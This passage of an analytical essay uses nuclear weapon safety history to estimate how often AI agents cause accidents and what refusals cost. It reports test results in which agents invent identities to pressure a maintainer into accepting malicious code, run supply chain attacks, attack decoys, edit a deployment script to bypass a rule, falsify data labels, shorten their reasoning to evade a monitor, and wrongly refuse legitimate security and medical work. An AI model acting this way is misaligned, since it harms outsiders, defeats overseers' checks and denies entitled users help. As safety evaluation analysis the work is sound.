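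Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapon safety at Sandia, reviewed the accident in 1969. He wrote that the first bomb had four safety mechanisms and that the crash had defeated three of them, leaving "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" to prevent a catastrophe. Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *final switch goldsboro 1961* (2013) points out that his memo corrected a popular account that had exaggerated the bomb's power, but he still thought the bomb had come very close to exploding. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary at the time of the crash, later said that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted an explosion.

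The argument against this alarm is that the last switch worked as intended, and that the second bomb was not close to detonating despite its "armed" switch. Designers use several safeguards because they expect some to fail.

However, Jones's view seems better supported. The breakup of the aircraft defeated the other three mechanisms together, a common-cause failure, so the bomb had much less protection than four independent mechanisms would have given. The remaining switch was also unreliable. Jones knew of flights on which short circuits or human error had moved such switches out of the safe position. Many had small motors that ran on a 28-volt signal from the aircraft, so a loose wire could turn them just as a deliberate command would. The second bomb showed that the force of a crash could also turn the switch. These facts don't establish a probability, but an engineer would have struggled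 to defend one as low as one in 50,000.

The accident also exposed a mistake in how designers had chosen their safeguards. Several of the mechanisms responded to physical signs of a deliberate attack, such as the removal of a pin or a fall through the air. But a bomb that falls from a disintegrating aircraft goes through much the same events as one dropped on purpose, so a safeguard that depends on those signs can fail in the kind of accident it is meant to guard against.

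### One in a billion and one in a million

In 1964 a B-58 bomber slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and caught fire, exposing its five weapons to extreme cold and then intense heat, a combination their designers hadn't anticipated. Crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered radioactive material. The air force stopped flying armed bombers on alert the day after the Greenland crash.

By then the military had several ways of stating how safe a weapon was. Weaver says it was often unclear whether a probability applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a lifetime. Some agencies assumed that an accident had happened, while others multiplied the probability by the chance of an accident, which made the same weapon look far safer.

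In 1968 Carl Walske set a limit on accidental arming in two letters. He chaired the committee that linked the Defense Department with the Atomic Energy Commission, which was then responsible for building nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (House Armed Services Committee, 1990) reproduces his criteria, which engineers now call the Walske criteria.

| Situation | Highest acceptable probability | Unit |
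|---|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation | One in a billion | Per weapon, over its lifetime |
| Abnormal conditions, such as a crash or fire | One in a million | Per weapon, for each exposure or accident |
| The high explosive detonates at a single point | One in a million | Per such detonation |

The first two limits apply to a premature nuclear detonation caused by faulty components. They apply only before the weapon receives its prearm signal, an early step in arming, and only if it has received no other signals apart from specified ones, such as those for monitoring. In "normal" conditions, the weapon must survive without losing any reliability. In "abnormal" conditions, it isn't expected to remain fully reliable, but it must still be safe. The third limit covers any nuclear explosion equivalent to more than four pounds of TNT, and the weapon must meet it through its basic nuclear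 design, without a separate safety device.

These limits are far stricter than the earlier ones. The 1957 report would have allowed a one in 500,000 chance that faulty components would accidentally set off a ready weapon larger than 10 kilotons. Walske's limit for normal conditions is 2,000 times lower. In an arsenal of 10,000 weapons, it allows a one in 100,000 chance that any of them will explode because of a fault during their lifetimes.

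Walske also separated two questions that others had mixed together: how often bombers crash, and how likely a weapon is to detonate if one does. The limit for accidents applies only to the second, because a weapon designer can neither control nor easily predict how often bombers crash. Designers therefore can't meet the limit by arguing that crashes are rare.

The criteria cover less than the 1957 goal, though. They leave out human error, which the 1957 report predicted would be the main cause of accidents, because a designer can't take responsibility for every mistake a maintenance crew might make. A weapon can therefore meet the standard and still be dangerous because of how people handle it, so "one in a billion" is not the total risk of an accidental nuclear explosion.

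### Designing for accidents that nobody has imagined

Compliance with Walske's limits was hard to verify from the accident record. Wolfgang counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. But even if each accident had carried a 2% chance of an explosion, the country would have had slightly better than even odds of getting through all 32 without one. Many of those accidents also involved removable capsules, so they are weak evidence about the safety of sealed weapons.

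Engineers at Sandia began heating, crushing and burning components to find out how they behaved. The tests showed that circuit boards could melt and create new connections, and that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. Designers had assumed that soldered joints would separate in a fire and leave the weapon harmless. The engineers displayed the damaged parts in a "burned board room" to persuade managers and visiting officials.

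Nobody could test every combination of fire, impact and stray electricity, so Sandia looked for a design that would be safe even in an accident its engineers hadn't foreseen. The published papers describe three principles.

*Isolation* keeps energy away from the parts needed for detonation. The designers put those parts behind a barrier that blocks outside electricity, including lightning. An authorised signal still has to get through, so the barrier has openings guarded by strong switches called stronglinks, which should stay locked even in a severe accident.

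*Incompatibility* means that the signal that opens a stronglink is unlike anything an accident could produce. The old switches responded to ordinary electrical power, which was all over the aircraft, whereas a modern stronglink responds to a long, specific pattern of pulses. A person has to supply the pattern that indicates human intent, because it is not stored in the weapon. A wrong pattern locks the switch. A second stronglink typically responds to a pattern that shows the weapon is following its expected flight path. A weapon falling from a broken aircraft might follow part of that path, but the fall can't supply the first pattern.

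*Inoperability* deals with accidents severe enough to destroy the barrier or the stronglinks. The weapon cannot detonate without a component called a weaklink, which designers make from a material that fails early, for example by melting at a fairly low temperature. Wolfgang compares the stronglink to a steel padlock and the weaklink to an ice cream bar. In a fire, the ice cream melts before the padlock softens. In the same way, the weaklink fails and disables the weapon before the stronglinks fail.

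Donnell calls the combined result "assured safety", meaning the energy stays out until the weapon has permanently stopped working. The argument rests on physical facts, such as melting points, so engineers don't have to predict how a particular accident will unfold.

### Where the small numbers come from

It is hard to prove that even a well-understood switch has no more than a one-in-a-million chance of failing. Wolfgang says that engineers would have to test tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, more than the factory would ever make for the weapons. They instead use several safety subsystems, each with no more than a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, and multiply the probabilities together.

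In normal conditions a weapon has three such subsystems, which gives a chance of one in a billion. An accident may destroy the first, a simple internal switch, so the engineers count only the two stronglinks, which gives one in a million. In a hot enough fire the stronglinks eventually become unreliable too, and the weaklink has to fail before they do.

Multiplying the subsystems' failure probabilities is valid only if they fail independently, which Weaver says becomes harder to ensure as a weapon becomes more complex. Three mechanisms at Goldsboro did not fail independently. The one-in-a-million figure therefore comes from a design argument rather than an observed failure rate. William Stevens, a former Sandia official, wrote in a history released by the National Security Archive (2022) that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

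### A limit without a deadline

Walske's criteria applied to new weapons, but thousands of older ones were already in service. In the mid-1970s Sandia reviewed these and found that in some accidents it couldn't predict when a weapon would detonate, or even say how unsafe the weapon was. Senior officials replied, in effect, that no weapon had yet exploded by accident, so they could commission more studies and improve the stockpile gradually.

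Sandia developed its new safety design in 1972, and the first bomb to use it entered service in 1977. By 1990, according to Weaver, only half of the weapons in the stockpile had it, partly because refitting older weapons was expensive and the military gave priority to building new ones.

The House panel that reviewed this history in 1990 recommended that, in any dispute, a system should have to be proven safe, and that a lack of evidence of danger should not be enough. This matters a great deal when the limit is one in a million, because a weapon that is 1,000 times too dangerous will probably still go decades without an accident. Waiting for evidence of danger therefore means, in practice, ignoring the limit. An organisation that sets such a limit should also decide what to do with equipment that can't meet it, and by what date.

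### Locks against people

The unique signal protects against accidents. To prevent unauthorised use, the United States also fits many weapons with a *permissive action link*, which the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* defines as a device that prevents arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code.

Military officers have long worried that such devices could also prevent authorised use, violating the "always" half of the always/never dilemma. A lock can jam, or its code may not reach the crew in time. When Sandia proposed an extra safety switch for missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected that it would make the warheads less reliable. The 1957 report also expressed doubt that the armed services would accept any further loss of reliability.

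This objection is reasonable, but it can be expressed as a number. One set of requirements quoted in the 1957 report limited the chance that a high-yield weapon would be a dud because of its arming and fuzing system to one in 200, and the chance of premature detonation to one in 50,000. A proposed lock that jammed once in 1,000 uses would take up a fifth of the allowance for duds, and the military could then decide whether the extra protection was worth it. An organisation that limits only accidental activation will find it hard to tell when it has added too many locks, because it hasn't decided how often it can accept a failure to activate.

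### How far the precedent carries

A nuclear weapon has one intended use, so it is easy to define an accident as, for example, an explosion before anyone sends the arming signals. Accidents are harder to define for a language model, because it has many legitimate uses and the same action can be correct on one computer and disastrous on another. Walske's first two limits wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face incident, because they stop applying once someone starts to arm the weapon, and OpenAI had deliberately switched the capability on. An AI developer also needs a limit for accidents that happen while the capability is on.

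Designers also understand a weapon's physical mechanism well. They know which parts a detonation requires and at what temperature a weaklink will fail. Nobody can identify an equivalent part of a language model that, when it breaks, reliably disables exploit-writing and leaves everything else intact. The nuclear approach suits limits on what an agent can act on better than limits on what a model knows, because engineers do know that an agent can't change a database it can't reach.

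Incompatibility has a further weakness when applied to AI. An agent may search for a way past a barrier, as OpenAI's agents did, whereas lightning doesn't search for the pattern that opens a stronglink. The probability that a random signal will open a barrier is therefore a poor guide to whether such an agent will get past it.

Walske's numerical limits don't transfer directly to AI either. Serious accidents to nuclear weapons are rare, so one in a million per accident is a demanding limit. If an AI service handles ten million tasks a day, a limit of one in a million per task would allow ten accidents a day. Many AI accidents would also do far less harm than a nuclear explosion, so applying Walske's limits to them would waste money and make useful functions unavailable.

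The 1957 method of dividing a tolerable total still works. Suppose the owners of the online shop whose coding agent fixes bugs will accept one accidental change to the live customer database every ten years. If the agent handles 20,000 tasks a year, the limit is a one in 200,000 chance per task. If the shop later gives the agent ten times as much work, the limit has to fall to one in two million.

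The shop's owners can also use Walske's separate limit for accidents. One danger in the shop's inventory was that someone would copy the live database's address into the staging settings. The owners can set a maximum probability that the agent changes a real customer's record once that mistake has happened, without knowing how often employees will make it. An engineer can then make the mistake on purpose in a sealed copy of the system and count how often the agent changes a customer record.

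## Estimating how often accidental activation will happen

The online shop's owners will accept at most one accidental change to the live customer database per 200,000 tasks. An engineer can estimate whether their coding agent meets that limit by dividing the number of accidents in a test or operating record by the number of chances for one to happen. However, people disagree about what counts as an accident or a chance.

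### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counted carefully after its test of Mythos 5 went wrong in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers wanted to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack. They ran seven models 122 times in total. They left internet access on so agents could download tools, and they switched off the developers' classifiers.

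In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, but another 122 runs would probably give a different number. The textbook 95% confidence interval, with *p* as the observed rate and *n* as the number of runs, is

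p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

which gives 3.3% to 13.1%. Wilson's method, which is more accurate when events are few, gives 4.5% to 14.4%.

The average also combines models with very different rates. Mythos 5 produced 9 of the 10 runs in 43 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol produced the other in 35. The remaining five models produced none in 44 attempts. Wilson's method puts the rate between 11% and 35% for Mythos 5 and between 0.5% and 15% for Sol, so the size of the gap between them is uncertain.

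Both formulas assume the runs were independent, but these were not. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. If the 122 runs carried only as much information as 30 independent ones, the interval would widen to 3% to 23%.

The count also depends on the definition of an accident. AISI had earlier measured cheating, which it defines as any action outside the scope of a test, whether or not it touched the real world. The Decoder reports that Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs by this measure, and that the rates for five models ranged from 7.8% to 14.1%. AISI found that models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked and often didn't mention it in their reasoning, so relying on a model's own account will undercount accidents.

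### Two tests that disagree about Astra

OpenAI's decoy test, in which Sol attacked the decoys and Astra did not, used the hardest tasks in ExploitGym. The testers hid a second copy of the answer in a nearby service that the agent had no permission to attack. Breaking into that service took considerable effort, but less than the assigned task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. The company's earlier announcement gave the figure as 56%.

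AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra in a different simulation, again with the classifiers off. The agent faced a difficult security exercise, its earlier attempts had failed, and somebody seemed to have left internet access on. Other language models simulated the outside world's responses. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people use, in 29.2% of runs. Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

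Astra is far safer than Sol by the first test but almost five times as dangerous by the second. The results differ partly because OpenAI counted attempts, whereas AISI counted completed attacks, which take skill, and Astra is much more skilled. On a later AISI range with no planted way in, Astra gained administrator control in every completed run and Sol in none, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). But skill can't explain the whole difference, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often.

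The clarity of the boundary probably matters more. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on decoys like these, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and a service next to the assigned target may have looked like the same kind of temptation. In AISI's simulation, the instructions did not at first mention the internet. The system card gives an AISI count of 60 attacks in 499 runs under those instructions, and only 2 in 500 once the testers ruled the internet out more explicitly. (The 60 in 499 is 12%, not 29.2%, perhaps because the two figures come from different versions of the test or count different things.)

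Astra also often asked for permission, and sometimes took an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval. It seems to respect limits it recognises but to treat unclear ones as permission to act. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its behaviour.

Results for the same two models vary just as widely across other tests in the system card.

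| Situation | Event | Safeguards | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office task blocked by a warning | Looks for a way round | Off | 64% | 19% |
| Very hard hacking task with decoys nearby | Attacks a decoy | Off | 55.4% | 0% |
| Office task designed to invite mistakes | Any harmful side effect | Instructions on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Hacking exercise with the internet apparently left on (AISI) | Completes a supply chain attack | Classifiers off | 6.3% | 29.2% |
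| Ordinary coding at OpenAI, simulated | Action a user would strongly object to | Normal coding product and its instructions | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Sol's rates differ by a factor of nearly 500. An accident rate therefore depends on the situation as well as the model, so an operator who wants to use an existing rate should look for one from a test that resembles the planned use.

### What a clean record can prove

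Astra scored zero in the decoy test, but its true rate could be higher. If an agent causes an accident with probability *p* on each run, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small. Setting that chance to 5% gives *np* ≈ 3. So after *n* clean runs, we can be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean runs | Highest rate still plausible |
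|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 600,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The shop's limit is in the third row. At 20,000 tasks a year, its agent would have to work for 30 years without an accident to show that it meets this limit. The last row matches the limit that the Walske criteria set for a nuclear weapon in a crash. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the hard AISI range cost $168, so three million runs would cost about $500 million. A single accident would raise the number of runs needed to about 4.7 million. A new version of the model would need a new test.

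Small tests can easily miss a rare problem. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task set by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Apollo ran Sol only 100 times on the same task, which was enough because Sol falsified labels in 36 of those runs. If Apollo had also stopped at 100 runs for Astra, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsified labels.

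OpenAI's simulation of ordinary coding was much larger, at 54,218 tasks. Its monitor never gave either model the highest severity rating, which is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, that excludes a rate above about one in 18,000 for events the monitor can detect. A service handling a million similar tasks a day could still have up to about 55 such events daily.

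### Which runs to count

The estimated rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. When Anthropic searched for break-ins by its models, it first found them in six of about 141,000 runs, or about one in 23,500. After finding a seventh, it widened the search to 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to security, and found no other case as serious. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, roughly 3,000 times lower than the first rate.

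Claude had not become safer between the two searches. Most of the runs Anthropic added gave Claude little opportunity to attack anyone, and an automated first pass found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of the transcripts.

It is more useful to ask separately how often somebody connects a test to the internet by mistake and what the model does then. Walske likewise separated how often crashes happen from what a weapon does in one. Anthropic investigated what the model does by recreating elements of the incidents in simulations. In a misconfigured exercise whose only solution was out of bounds, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took such actions about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

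An operator who has a rate per run can convert it into a rate per year. If an agent does *n* tasks a year, each with accident probability *p*, the expected number of accidents is *n × p*, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At exactly its limit, the shop would expect 0.1 accidents a year. The chance of at least one is 9.5% in one year and 63% over ten years.

This conversion works only if the tested runs resemble the year's work. Multiplying AISI's 8.2% by the shop's 20,000 tasks would predict 1,640 attacks on outsiders a year, far too many for an agent that fixes bugs. OpenAI's coding simulation is a better match. OpenAI replayed its staff's past coding tasks up to the last turn of each conversation, then let the model produce that turn while another model supplied the results of its actions. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns as serious. In one, a rule allowed only code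 from the main branch to go live, and Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception.

At that rate the shop would see 12 or 13 serious flags a year. It would meet its limit only if fewer than one in 125 of those flagged actions changed the live database. That may be true, but the shop would need to run its own tests to find out. OpenAI cautions that its staff's work differs from that of its customers.

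### Barriers that fail together

No practical test can demonstrate a very low rate of accidental activation, but engineers can estimate one by multiplying the failure rates of separate barriers, as Sandia did. If two independent barriers each fail once in 1,000 times, both will fail together once in a million times. Three thousand trials of each barrier without a failure would support that figure, instead of three million trials of the whole system.

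But suppose that 5% of each barrier's failures come from a cause that defeats the other one too, such as a shared password or a configuration file that controls both. The probability of losing both is then

(0.05 × 0.001) + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

or about 5 in 100,000, which is 50 times worse than one in a million. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, the shared causes. Adding a third barrier with the same weakness would hardly change the result, because the shared cause would defeat that one as well. Cutting the shared fraction from 5% to 1% would lower the figure to about 1 in 100,000.

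The shared fraction is the hardest number to measure. Testing each barrier separately doesn't measure it, and thousands of tests of both barriers together may not produce an event that happens 5 times in 100,000. Engineers can look for shared causes only by tracing what each barrier depends on.

With AI, the model may be the common cause of both barriers failing. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning works best when the model writes that reasoning out in full. OpenAI found that just telling Astra about such a monitor could lead it to shorten its reasoning disproportionately, which occasionally let it evade the monitor. If a model explains its reasoning least in the runs where it breaks a rule, using the monitor's average miss rate will make the pair of barriers look safer than it is.

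### When an extra safeguard causes an accident

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about guarding nuclear sites, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that an added safeguard can even make a system less safe. The new part may itself cause a failure. People may become less careful because they assume somebody else is checking, and managers who feel well protected may take bigger risks.

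The Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan is an example of the first problem. In 1966 a metal plate that engineers had added for safety came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Similarly, the agents reached the internet through OpenAI's package service, which was a substitute for direct internet access. Something like the second problem occurred in AISI's simulation when Astra asked for approval and an automatic reply handed the decision back to it.

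The usual reply is that redundancy has worked very well in systems such as airliners, and that a safeguard is worth adding if it prevents more accidents than it causes. Suppose a system has 5 accidents per 100,000 tasks and a new monitor would stop half of them. The monitor would do net harm only if it caused more than 2.5 new accidents per 100,000 tasks, and most monitors probably wouldn't.

The two positions are compatible, because Sagan does not claim that redundancy always backfires. His argument is a good reason to include each barrier's own faults in the estimate, and to prefer barriers that add little to the system. For example, taking a password away from an agent adds no component that could break, while a monitor that can halt any task has to connect to every task and may halt the wrong one. Sagan's points about carelessness and overconfidence are harder to quantify, but an estimate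 that leaves them out will probably be too low.

### A thousand holders

So far the estimates have concerned a single operator. A developer who ships a capability to many customers has to consider all of them together. Suppose that 1,000 organisations have a hazardous capability switched on, and that each has a 0.1% chance of an accident in a year. Each could reasonably regard that as a small risk. But the chance that at least one of them has an accident is

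1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To bring the chance of an accident somewhere down to 1% a year, each of the 1,000 organisations would have to reduce its own risk to about one in 100,000. If the developer instead shipped the capability switched off and only 50 organisations switched it on, the chance would fall to about 5%, even if none of those 50 became more careful. This calculation ignores accidents among the other 950, whose locks could still fail.

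It also assumes that the holders' accidents are unrelated. If every accident came from one faulty update that reached all 1,000 organisations, the chance of any accident in a year would be only 0.1%, but they would all have one at the same time. The expected number of accidents is one a year in both cases. A developer that could cope with one accident but not a thousand at once should worry more about shared accidents, even though the chance of having any accident in a given year is much lower.

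### From an unguarded test to normal use

Most of the alarming rates come from tests with some safeguards switched off. These tests show what a model may do once those safeguards have failed, and they are a good way to find unforeseen routes to an accident. They do not give the accident rate in normal use, because they measure only how often the model tries something harmful once a dangerous situation has arisen. An operator also needs to estimate how often that situation arises and how often the remaining safeguards miss the attempt.

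Accidental activation may be more common in normal use than the unguarded rate suggests, because normal use may include situations that the testers never tried. Before its incidents, Anthropic had never tested a model on a security exercise that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real. The model may also behave differently during testing because it suspects a test. Astra said it suspected one in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on the reasoning setting, so Apollo regarded the low rates of misbehaviour as weak evidence either way.

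An operator also cannot assume that a safeguard will help a new model as much as it helped the last one. In OpenAI's office tests, instructions about when to ask the user cut Sol's rate of harmful side effects from 18.8% to 8.0%, but cut Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%.

The shop can estimate all three things for one row of its inventory, in which someone copies the live database's address into the staging settings. Suppose its records show that this happened twice in five years, and that the agent completed about 50 tasks each time before anyone noticed. Suppose also that when an engineer makes the same mistake in a sealed copy, the agent changes a customer record in 3 of 100 tasks. The chance of at least one change during 50 tasks is then 78%. Two mistakes in five years is 0.4 a year, so the shop should expect an accident about every three years, well over its limit of one every ten.

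But both inputs are uncertain. Two mistakes in five years are compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every 20 years to 1.4 a year, and 3 in 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 8.5%. The low ends together give an accident about every 50 years and the high ends give more than one a year, so the estimate can't establish whether the agent meets the limit.

The estimate can still help the shop decide what to build. Suppose the staging system uses its own password, which the live database rejects 99 times out of 100. The shop would then expect an accident only about once in 70 years, even on the pessimistic figures. But if the live password is stored in the same settings file as the live address, someone who copies the whole file will bypass both barriers.

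## Estimating what is lost while the capability is off

The online shop now has a rough estimate of how often its agent would change live customer data by accident. To choose a default, a developer or operator also needs to know what is lost while a capability is off. This is harder to find out because there is often no record that anything went wrong when a user gives up on a refused request, whereas somebody may eventually notice the damage from an accident.

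An estimate should count four losses. The system may refuse legitimate requests, and people entitled to the capability may have to wait while someone arranges access. Other users would benefit from the capability but never switch it on, and some move to a tool with weaker safeguards.

### The blocked analysis at Hugging Face

The clearest case comes from Hugging Face, which OpenAI's test agents broke into in July 2026. Its responders had to work out from a log of more than 17,000 events what the intruder had done, which credentials it had touched, and which of its activity was a decoy. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first sent the material to frontier models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code.

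The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where no provider screens the requests. The team ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished an analysis in hours that would usually take days. Running the model there also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

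Hugging Face advised other defenders to vet a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an incident. It wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and passed its feedback to the providers.

*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, who said the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security" and that American models shouldn't have limits on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. But Sacks considers only how the guardrails hindered defenders. The models that broke into Hugging Face were running with their guardrails reduced, so the incident is also an example of the harm guardrails are meant to prevent.

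The case proves that the loss can come in an emergency, when it does the most harm, but it doesn't show how common such losses are. The technology news site The Stack pointed out that Hugging Face did not name the models it tried first. Hugging Face also did not say how much time it lost before switching. The comparison of hours with days is between AI and the usual methods, so it doesn't measure the harm done by the block.

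The responders' request also wasn't very dangerous, since they wanted a model to read attack code rather than launch an attack. The providers' lock blocked more than the hazardous capability, and much of what is lost under default-off comes from locks that are too broad in this way.

### How often models refuse legitimate security work

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured wrongful refusals with 2,390 prompts from an American student competition. The students defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. Three models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. They refused 43.8% of requests for help hardening a system's settings, 34.3% for malware analysis and 18.9% for incident response.

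These figures are approximate, because the researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm unable to". They checked the method on 200 responses. The search labelled half of them refusals, while human readers labelled only 35%, and the two labels differed for a fifth of the sample. So about 35% of the responses flagged by the search were not refusals, and about 5% of the unflagged ones were. If those error rates hold for the whole set, the overall refusal rate stays at about 12%, but the rate for malware analysis falls to about 26%.

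The models also date from 2024, and the results may not carry over to other kinds of request. The models refused none of the students' log-analysis prompts, yet the providers blocked log analysis at Hugging Face, probably because the logs there contained large amounts of real attack code. An operator should therefore test a model on the material it will have to handle in an emergency. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives the same advice to any team that plans to use a commercial model during an incident.

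Models refused more often when a prompt mentioned authorization, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team. They refused 21.8% of these prompts and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed the mentions of authorization, the refusal rate for the first group fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned to associate such claims with attackers who lie about their purpose. Legitimate users therefore can't count on an explanation to get help, and may need a way to prove outside the conversation that they are entitled to it.

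### Refusals in biology and medicine

Measurements from 2026 cover newer models, mostly in biology. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models similarly worded protein-design tasks at three levels of risk, changing the target protein. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 tasks adapted from published research. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) used standard medical questions.

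| Measured by | Legitimate requests | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Weidener and colleagues | Design tasks involving harmless human proteins | 20.0% overall, and from 0% to 91.5% by model |
| Wintermute and colleagues | Routine research tasks | From 7% to 74%, by model and software |
| Okonkwo and colleagues | Medical exam questions, put to Fable 5 | 17.4% |
| Okonkwo and colleagues | Rare diseases to diagnose from symptoms, put to Fable 5 | 99.4% |

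The ranges are too wide for an average to describe any particular model well. The tasks were also not typical of what users ask, because Wintermute and colleagues chose research that often contains alarming words. One example was designing proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which is similar to antivenom work. Across a wider set of 52 models, *BioTIER* (2026) found that most answered the large majority of harmless biology questions.

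The medical results are harder to attribute to the choice of questions. Two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused almost none of the medical questions. Fable 5 failed to correctly answer 258 exam questions, mostly because it refused, and all three other models answered 215 of those correctly. Rewording the diagnosis request in neutral terms left about 91% of the refusals in place.

Some of this is deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company set its filters to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, with a larger safety margin than at any earlier launch. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the company also admitted its new security filter would interrupt routine coding and debugging more often. Anthropic has since narrowed the biology filter, as its *Improving Fable 5's biology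 safeguards* describes, so the medical refusal rates may now be lower.

A safety margin is reasonable if it catches more dangerous requests, but extra refusals don't always make a system safer. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% of the harmless protein tasks and all of the riskiest ones. Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the harmless tasks but had no room to improve on the riskiest, since Opus 4.5 had already refused them all. Grok 4.20 refused 3.0% of the harmless tasks and 81.7% of the riskiest. Wintermute and colleagues found that most systems refused routine research more often than requests with a hidden hazard, apparently because the filters reacted to the wording. A developer can reduce this part of the loss without accepting more accidents by making the lock more accurate.

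How much a user loses from a refusal also depends on whether the system then passes the request to a weaker model. If it does, the user loses only the difference between that model's answer and the one the stronger model would have given. Anthropic designed Fable 5 to pass requests on in this way, but Okonkwo and colleagues saw no sign of it in the 1,945 refusals they collected through the API. Operators should check whether it happens in their own software.

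### Waiting for access

OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security and long-running agent tasks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the company also conceded that limiting Astra's security functions would prevent some businesses and agencies from fixing weaknesses. OpenAI did not say how often either would happen.

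An estimate of the loss should use the refusal rate among the people who need the capability, not the rate across all traffic. For an earlier model, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page predicted that its safeguards would affect "a very small portion of traffic", but a small portion of all traffic can be a large share of defenders' requests. Suppose that a filter stops one request in 1,000, that one request in 100 concerns security, and that all the stopped requests concern security. The filter then stops 10% of security requests.

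A user whose request looks suspicious can also lose access to the whole service. OpenAI warns in its developer documentation that it may temporarily withdraw a customer's access to its security models if traffic looks suspicious. If the customer hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier, the whole organisation may lose access. One analyst who uploads malware could then lock out colleagues during an incident. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, gave flagged accounts as a reason to prefer open models during an attack. His company's business depends on open models, but OpenAI's documentation supports his point.

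The loss from a delay is its length multiplied by the loss per hour. A researcher who waits two days for approval may do something else in the meantime, but during a break-in the intruder keeps working while the defenders wait. Programmes that vet users in advance can shorten the wait, but only for those who apply before they need access.

### Users who never switch it on

Some people who could have a capability and would benefit from it leave it off because that is the default. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that people are much more likely to choose an option if it is already selected for them. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83).

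For a yes-or-no choice, a standard formula converts an effect of size *d* into a ratio of odds:

odds ratio = e^(π × d ÷ √3)

With *d* at 0.68, the odds ratio is about 3.4. Suppose that 90% of eligible users would keep a capability on if it were on by default, which is odds of 9 to 1. Dividing by 3.4 gives odds of 2.6 to 1, so about 72% would turn it on if it were off by default. The ends of the confidence interval give 67% and 77%.

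But an average effect is a poor guide to a particular case. Several of the 58 studies found no significant effect, and two found a negative one. White and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, cite an I² of 98% for the meta-analysis, which means that nearly all the variation between its results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Jachimowicz and colleagues could explain part of this variation. Defaults influenced consumer choices more than environmental ones, and they had more influence when people took the default as a recommendation or as the status quo.

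Time pressure may explain some of the rest. *The Limits of Defaults* reports four experiments and a meta-analysis that added four pilot studies. Defaults had a larger effect when people had to decide quickly, and a trivial or no effect when they had longer.

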